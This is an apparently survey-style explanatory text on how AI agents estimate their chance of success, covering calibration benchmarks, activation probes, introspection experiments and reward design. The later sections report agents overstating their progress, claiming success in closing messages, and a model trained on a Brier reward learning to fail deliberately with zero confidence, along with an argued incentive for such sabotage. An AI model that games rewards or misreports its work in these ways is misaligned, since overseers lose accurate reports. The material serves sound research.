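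When a model judges its own work, it may lack the same knowledge it needed to avoid the mistake. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted one command-line task 32 times and succeeded once. It then rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes, and it picked the successful attempt as the best only 3% of the time, no better than chance. The larger GLM-5.2, choosing from the same 32 attempts, picked the successful one every time.

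Small models can also give confidence scores that are of little use. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B for its confidence at each step in three text environments. The scores had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, about the same as guessing (0.5), though training can raise it considerably.

### From one answer to a whole task

An agent's confidence has to cover its whole trajectory, the sequence of observations, reasoning, tool calls and actions in one attempt at a task. If a task takes 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. An agent should therefore be much less sure of completing a long task than of getting any single step right.

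That calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Agents often repair their mistakes, for example by running a test and fixing the errors it reveals. If the agent catches and repairs four failures in five, each step has only a 0.2% chance of doing lasting damage, and the chance of success after 50 steps rises to about 90%. Tools add uncertainty from outside the model. For example, a search engine may return an outdated page. Inspecting the model won't reveal this, but the agent can sometimes find out by checking a second source.

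The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues use a two-step example based on a coin flip to show what goes wrong when they aren't. In a similar coding example, an agent has to make two edits to each of many projects. Half the projects use the old version of a library and half use the new one. The agent can't tell which version a project uses, so it gives each edit a 50% chance of working.

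Suppose first that both edits work only with the old version. Each succeeds in half the projects, so the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step, and the whole task succeeds in 50% of projects. Now suppose the first edit works only with the old version and the second only with the new. Each edit still succeeds half the time, but the task never does. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. In general, with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the outcomes,

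P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here the second term is 0.25ρ, where ρ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Confidence in each separate step contains no information about ρ.

Multiplying the chances of success for each step gives the probability that all steps succeed if each chance assumes that all earlier steps succeeded. In the first case those chances are 50% and 100%. But an agent's stated confidence in its next step depends on what it has observed, which may not reveal an earlier mistake.

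Lin and colleagues measured this dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A step was more likely to succeed when the earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole run. This kind of dependence therefore can't explain why agents overestimate their chances. The error more likely lies in the confidence they report.

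The alternative is to ask the agent at several checkpoints how likely the whole task is to succeed, then compare each estimate with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint, because early caution can cancel out later overconfidence when the checkpoints are pooled. This happened in their tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

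Early confidence estimates may be poor because the agent has not yet settled on an approach. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open-weight models difficult research questions, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages, and asked them to state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the token-based scores exceeded 0.60. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the models abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs.

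In one of those runs, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the right person's page. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped below 60% would have ended the run just before it found the answer.

### Single-answer signals on agent tasks

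In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested how well these signals predict whether a completed trajectory succeeded. They used 478 tasks in four sets: one from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool calls, and three from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated retail, airline or telecom customer. The five models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3. Each model attempted every task once, and the researchers sampled three further runs to measure consistency.

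| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 |
| Stated confidence or P(True) | one model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between final messages | three more runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between types of action | three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on outcome, judged by another model | three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

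The averages use the best variant for each combination of model and task set, so they favor families with many variants. Token probabilities did badly despite this advantage, largely because their performance depends on how the scores from different turns are combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the answer probabilities over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23, meaning failures usually scored higher than successes. Across models and tasks, 91 of 240 token-based results fell below 0.5, although only 21 did so by more than chance could explain.

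Comparing what the agents did worked better than comparing their closing messages, in which they may claim success regardless of the outcome. Agreement can still mislead when an agent mostly fails. On telecom tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing failed attempts with each other, and its AUROC was 0.34.

Self-judgement was the best low-compute option on average, but its calibration was erratic. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.05 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, while the ECE of self-judgement scores reached 0.56 elsewhere. The task sets were small, and a typical AUROC was uncertain by about ±0.10, so the ranking of the better methods isn't settled. Developers would have to test them on their own agents and tasks.

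### Scores fitted to whole trajectories

If no single signal is reliable, a developer can combine many signals in a small statistical model fitted to past runs labeled as successes or failures. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a run. The features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, how it looks at the start and end of the run, and how long the run is. A logistic regression turns them into a probability of success. One version, HTC-Reduced, keeps only the most useful features.

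They tested it on eight benchmarks with agents built on six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.1. The table shows results for three of the benchmarks: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Last-step token probability, rescaled | HTC-Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
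| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On the hardest benchmark, the calibration error fell by a factor of about 20, but discrimination, the ability to tell which runs would fail, barely changed. The fitted model had mostly learned how low its scores should be. The baseline rescaled by temperature scaling probably did badly there because this method divides the log-odds of a probability by a constant, which can pull 0.9 down towards 0.5 but never below it. That helps little when an agent usually fails.

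Such a model may partly be detecting the length of a run, since agents in difficulty tend to keep going. Hathidara found that step number and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, matching or beating the trained agent's stated confidence in two of three environments. Length is a fair predictor once a run is over, but it does not help at the first step, when every run is equally long.

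A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate a property, here the likely success of a task, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) presents two such scores. The Action Representation Probe records the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. Latent Trajectory Dynamics uses 28 features that describe how much the activations change between stages of a run, such as from reasoning to action.

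Mammen and colleagues compared these scores with recalibrated token probabilities and with Zhang and colleagues' trajectory features, but not with stated confidence. The agents ran on three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They attempted 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, with up to ten turns for each task. The averages below cover the nine combinations of model and task type.

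| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 0.554 | 0.036 |
| Trajectory features (HTC) | 0.697 | 0.055 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.697 | 0.056 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.761 | 0.042 |

The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations, and Latent Trajectory Dynamics had the highest in the other. On average, though, the movement of activations was no more informative than features computed from token probabilities. The probe's advantage came from reading the activations themselves at the time the agent acted.

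The weakest confidence score also had the lowest average calibration error. On Python tasks with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where the agent succeeded 35.6% of the time, recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. Their Brier score was 0.230, almost the same as the 0.229 (0.356 × 0.644) that would result from giving every run a confidence of 35.6%. In effect, recalibration gave every run the average success rate, much like agent B in the first section's table.

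A probe adds almost no computation while the agent runs, but it requires access to the model's activations and hundreds of labelled runs. It may also need refitting if the model is trained further. The next section covers whether a model can itself use the information that a probe finds.

### How overconfident current agents are

Recent models' stated confidence is fairly accurate on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069, close to a human tester's 0.053. Calibration errors are much larger on agent tasks, mostly toward overconfidence.

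*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* covers 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes across several files. Each model reviewed finished patches from agents built on the same model and estimated their chance of success. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The reviewers' AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues measured at the end of research tasks. The difference may arise because a failed search often leaves an agent with no good answer, whereas a wrong patch can look finished.

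Falling confidence was no better a guide to whether a run would succeed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it dropped at least as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally. Recalibrating the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01.

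Suvarna and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone, before they had done anything. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. For one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their estimates for that task therefore seem to have reflected how easy it sounded more than what each model could do.

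In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household chores in which actions sometimes failed without an error message. After each task, the agent listed the requirements it had met and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. Calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.86. Late in a task, the agents overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread. The agent concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor. Such false reports tended to raise the agents' confidence in the final outcome.

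Models are often highly confident even when their answers are wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs gave a confidence of about 80% or more for 72% of their wrong answers on a question-answering test for agents.

Agents can overestimate or underestimate their own performance, depending on the model. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had coding agents rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on the tests, which left little room to overestimate. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70%, but their true scores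 were 7% and 14.5%.

Some of this miscalibration is easy to correct. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple two-parameter correction to each model's reported confidence and reduced the calibration error for all eight models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using stated confidence to rank an agent's attempts, and recalibrating it before treating it as a probability. This kind of recalibration doesn't change the ranking, so it would do little for the patch reviewers, who could hardly tell good patches from bad ones.

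| Source | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Hesitation over the next words | Confuses wording with facts; depends on how turns are combined |
| Agreement among samples, including semantic entropy | Outputs only | Several full attempts, plus a way to compare them | Answers or outcomes that vary between attempts | Misses mistakes the agent makes every time |
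| Verbalized confidence | Outputs only | A few tokens | The model's overall view of its chances | Too high; weak early in a task |
| Judgement of its own answer, such as P(True) | Outputs; token probabilities for P(True) | One more call | Errors the model can recognize on review | Accepts work that looks finished |
| Trajectory features | Token probabilities and labelled runs | Little once fitted | Patterns typical of failing runs | May mostly reflect length or the average success rate |
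| Probe on activations | Model internals and labelled runs | Little once fitted | Information about success that the output may not show | Unavailable for closed models; may need refitting when the agent or its tasks change |

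## Whether language models have access to their own internal states

A probe may find information about likely success in a model's activations, but the model may not use it when stating its confidence. Accurate self-reports don't show that it does, because a model can often judge its chances from features of the question, such as its topic. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions about capital cities right, but only 30 of 100 questions about minor treaties. If it states 90% confidence for every capital and 30% for every treaty, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.81, higher than most of the scores in the previous section. But anyone who knew the two success rates could have assigned the same numbers without access to the model's internal states.

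### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the model's report comes from a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

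The quiz about capitals and treaties can't establish privileged access, because an outside observer could guess from the topic how well the model is likely to do. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a model's activations without changing the text, so that someone who reads only the text sees nothing unusual.

An experiment of that kind may not prove second-order computation. As Singh and colleagues point out, a fixed rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the model's state. To rule this out, researchers would need a test in which a fixed rule and second-order computation would produce different results, along with evidence from inside the network. For example, they might find a component that can be switched off without making the model's answers worse,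 but that the model needs to tell its guesses from its knowledge.

This standard is hard to meet. On some philosophical accounts, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, and a model could more easily meet a standard that required only such inference. Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own activations.

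### Predicting their own behaviour

In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of it. They recorded how the first model responded to many prompts, then trained it to answer hypothetical questions about its responses, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They trained the second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, each model they tested predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it.

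The first model might have just memorized facts about itself during this training. To check, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, but did not train it on new answers to the hypothetical questions. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly shifted with its behaviour.

A model could predict the second character of its answer by starting to compute the answer and reading off that character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but not that it would be second-order computation. It would also be of limited use for judging confidence, since it shows what the model will answer and not whether the answer is right. The models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, which is a drawback for agents that run for many steps.

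Singh and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately, though the question did not reveal them. But the reports may have come from stored knowledge about how the models usually decide. An agent could likewise have learned that it often gets dates wrong without being able to notice that it is unsure of a particular date.

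Comşa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next token, after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues found that a different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature at least as accurately as the model that wrote the sentence. As Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models that Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and models asked for a "factual" one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting.

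These two sets of results are compatible. A model can predict its own answers by starting the computation that produces them. The sampling temperature takes effect only after the network has produced its probabilities, so the model's only evidence of it is the text that follows, which an outsider can also read.

### Detecting injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models something to detect that no reader of the text could see. The method is called concept injection:

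1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning inside the model.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, one of the network's successive stages of computation, while asking whether the model detects an injected thought.
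4. Count a success only if the model reports a thought before mentioning the word, names the right concept and stays coherent.

In tests with 50 random words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before naming it, because it could otherwise infer the thought from its own text. Neither model reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" out of context and only then reported an injection. In another, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

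Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The vectors did not make Claude more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which counts against a general bias toward yes. They might also have made Claude more likely to mention the word, with "yes" as the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore told Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections.

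When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of 50 trials. An agent at work gets no warning that its internal state may be abnormal, so the 20% figure probably overstates how often it would notice.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked about it. Claude normally described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether an output was its own.

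In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injection that had already ended. They added the vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, which had the same text in every trial. They removed the vector before asking the model about it, so the only trace left was in the intermediate results that the model stores for reuse later in the conversation. They then measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

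With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model can draw on its earlier activations, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%.

The document may not have worked by teaching the model where to look. A prompt that falsely described the intervention as a change to the model's weights did about as well as one that described it accurately. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

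### Changing an internal state through feedback

Other experiments test whether a model can control an internal state as well as report it. Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, then asked for a new sentence with a particular label. The activations shifted in the requested direction. But if the label corresponds to morally good sentences, a model can succeed by writing a kind sentence, without any access to its activations.

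Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by requiring the model to reply with the same sentence every time. They asked it to maximize a score without revealing what the score measured. After each reply, they used a probe to estimate, for example, how positive the model's internal representation of the sentence was, and gave the model the result as a score from 0 to 100. Each session had 50 rounds. Some sessions rewarded positive representations, some rewarded negative ones and some gave random scores.

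They ran the test on four Llama and Qwen models, using sentences about sentiment, ethics and factual truth, and measured both the probe's output and the model's own description of the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the rewarded direction. All the effects were small, shifting the probe's output by less than half a standard deviation. On the sentiment task, the representations became more positive over time even when the scores rewarded negativity or were random, so most of the change did not come from the models controlling their representations.

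Lindsey found that Claude could strengthen its internal representation of aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, but the instructions named aquariums. In the feedback experiment, a model has to discover what the score measures and then change it. The model could fail at either step, and Aoki and colleagues do not conclude that models lack the ability.

### Explanations that do not require introspection

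Singh and colleagues tested whether an outsider could match the accuracy of models' reports about their internal states. In one task, based on work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model has learned one answer (the capital of France is Paris) but its prompt gives a false one (Rome). The researchers measure how strongly the model's activations favour each answer, sort the results into three levels and ask the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the surrounding text. In predicting the strength of the learned answer, the classifiers scored 57% compared with Gemma 3's 48%, and 50% compared with Llama 3's 46%. This shows that an outsider can predict the label, but the models may do it in a different way.

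Their second check used Ji-An and colleagues' task of predicting labels based on activations, but made the visible cues useless by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe that defined the task. The new labels still described a real direction in the model's activations, which a model with full access to those activations could in principle have learned. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

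Concept injection avoids this problem, but Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't distinguish a report that someone altered the model's activations from a report that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but no one altered its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 also did well with two options and failed with three.

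Lindsey tested whether Claude could distinguish text from injected thoughts. Claude could copy a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated word that Lindsey had injected while it read the sentence. This is easier than the three-way test because the sentence gave Claude no reason to think of the injected word.

Injection can also make a model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that in open models it raised the score for "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey saw no such effect in Opus 4.1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on plain factual questions, but up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The bias therefore seems to depend on how firmly the model holds its answer, and it may have no firm answer to a question about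 its own activations.

Shiller (2026) reran the existing injection experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, a project for Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Shiller also tested how much of the results other explanations could account for, and looked at whether models deny having mental states because they have learned that an AI should. The results were "fairly messy", and Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though nothing yet settles the matter. Outsiders cannot run these tests on the most promising models, so Shiller puts the burden on the companies that make them to show that theirs are different.

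### Signals that do not reach the output

Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode". Claude had no training for the task and had to detect the injection in a single pass through its layers. On this view, a 20% success rate is a lower limit on what the model could do with practice.

The strongest evidence for a hidden ability comes from the model's intermediate layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Qwen-32B, which has 64 layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The model therefore answered "no" even though the injection had made a clear difference a few layers earlier.

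The cause may be the training that makes models behave as assistants. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Macar and colleagues, who found features in Gemma 3 27B that produce "no" unless earlier features suppress them. Removing the activation pattern associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives also rose. The ability was absent before assistant training, so this training seems to both create and limit it.

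| Model and condition | Reports after an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (must also name the concept) | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen-32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-32B, informative prompt | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Finding a signal in the middle layers doesn't show that the model recognizes the signal as a fact about itself. The injected concept may just persist in the activations, where researchers can read it. Qwen's results partly support this reading. The researchers were best able to recover which of nine concepts they had injected under a prompt where the model could not detect whether there had been an injection at all. With that prompt, they recovered the concept fairly well (99.9% of the time for programming, though never for cats or bread). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues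 accept this limit and claim only that the model can report interventions. They have not tested whether the hidden signal differs between an injection and an odd prompt.

Whether an agent is detecting a strange prompt or a disturbance in its activations matters less for a confidence monitor than for a theory of introspection, because either one gives the agent a reason to be careful. The agent would still need to act on the signal without being asked, and the experiments give little evidence of that.

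### Privileged knowledge of correctness

Detecting an injected thought about bread is very different from doubting an answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have privileged access to the correctness of their own answers. They gave questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded which ones each model answered correctly. They then trained probes to predict one model's success from activations at the end of the question, before any answer. Some probes used activations from the model that would answer, while others used activations from a different model that had seen the same question.

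On the full test sets, the outside model's activations usually predicted success about as well as the model's own. Gemma's activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

This comparison could hide real self-knowledge, because the two models were both right or both wrong in about 80% of factual cases. A sign that Llama will succeed is therefore also a good sign that Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On all three factual datasets, each model's own activations predicted its success better than the outside probe did. The advantage was about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

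Five per cent is very little in practice. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model as an outsider, Gemma's own activations beat the best alternative by 0.034 on TriviaQA. The reported figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, so even the better probe was barely above chance. The question selection also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because signs of its own success now point to the wrong prediction about Gemma. Nobody can pick out these questions in advance without knowing which model is right.

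The difference between subjects makes sense because nothing in a question about an obscure treaty shows which models learned the answer in training. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable reader can see. The advantage on factual questions appeared from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards and grew with depth, which fits a signal from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact.

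The experiment shows that the activations contain some private information about correctness, but it does not show that a model uses this information when stating its confidence. It covers only single questions and fairly small models. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, and their probes read the activations before the model had done any work, whereas an agent partway through a task has much more information available.

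### When privileged access matters

An agent can decide when to stop without privileged access to its internal states, as the household robot does using its log of failures. A score based on visible features has the advantage that developers can calculate it separately and check it against the agent's report.

Private information is more useful when the visible features are a poor guide to the particular model. An outside monitor learns a model's weaknesses from its past results, so it has little to work with when the model is new, and what it has learned may be out of date after further training. When GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions of that behaviour partly changed to match, without new training on the hypothetical questions. None of these experiments tested whether confidence works the same way, but if it does, an agent could notice a new weakness before anyone had collected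 enough failures to reveal it.

"Private" here means hidden from someone who sees only the text. A developer with access to the activations can train a probe, which may recover the same information more reliably than the model reports it. Users of closed models can usually see only the agent's report. They can compare its confidence with a second model's estimate when the evidence is visible. A report based on private evidence could give them new information, but they would find it harder to detect a false one. Lindsey is similarly concerned that better introspection, though it could make models more transparent, could also help them deceive.

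## Training an agent to state its chance of success

A developer can train an agent to state its confidence accurately, but the usual training for reasoning models discourages this. That training is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so the training favors guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response when a grader gives only 0 or 1 and gives 0 for abstaining. It also finds that most influential benchmarks grade this way.

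This reward also does not depend on the confidence a model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% of the questions correctly but gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

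The effect of training on an agent's confidence seems to depend on its tools. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model that had no tools with versions trained to use a search engine or run code. On HotpotQA questions that the model got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence rose from 86% without tools to 97% after search training. On competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 87% after training with code. They suggest that noisy search results inflate confidence, while the definite output of a program restrains it.

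### Rewarding an agent for admitting doubt

One remedy is to reward abstaining. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, it abstained on 55% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. It answered about 18% of all the questions correctly, slightly fewer than before, but gave far fewer wrong answers. However, the reward alone doesn't prevent excessive abstention, since a model that always abstained would receive the maximum reward.

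A penalty for wrong answers can set how confident a model must be before it should answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, and should abstain.

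An abstention shows that the agent's confidence is below the threshold, but not how far below. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

### The Brier reward

To get a full range of confidences, a developer can reward the stated number directly. Let c be the agent's stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is

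1 − (c − Y)²

An agent that says 0.9 and succeeds gets 0.99, and one that says 0.9 and fails gets 0.19. If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. With p = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 0.9 gives 0.43.

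A reward is called a proper scoring rule if an agent maximises its average reward by stating its true chance of success. Some sensible-looking rewards are not proper. One example is 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under this reward, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.58 on average by saying 0.3 but 0.70 by saying 0, so training would push its confidence towards the extremes.

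### The incentive to fail on purpose

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty when the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Any such rule works for predicting tomorrow's weather, as Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) note in *Predicting Own Action*, but an agent that predicts its own success can affect the outcome it predicts. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the same problem in companies, where a prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward people for sabotaging the product.

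An agent that succeeds with probability p and honestly reports p as its confidence gets an expected Brier reward of 1 − p(1 − p). With p = 0.3, that is 0.79. If the agent instead fails on purpose and reports a confidence of 0, it gets 1. It could get the same reward by making success certain and reporting a confidence of 1, but failing is usually much easier.

Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which also made its calibration error zero. Training can produce this behaviour without the model planning it, because training strengthens whatever outputs received more reward.

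The natural repair is to reward success as well. Suppose the agent gets 1 for succeeding plus the Brier reward multiplied by a weight w. An honest agent's expected total is

p + w[1 − p(1 − p)]

The slope of this total is 1 − w + 2wp, which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − w. The total therefore rises with p everywhere only if w is at most 1. If w is larger, an agent that fails deliberately scores w, which is more than it would score with an honest attempt whenever p is below 1 − 1/w.

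| Reward | Fails on purpose, says 0% | Honest, p = 0.3 | Honest, p = 0.6 | Certain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier only | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Success + Brier, w = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
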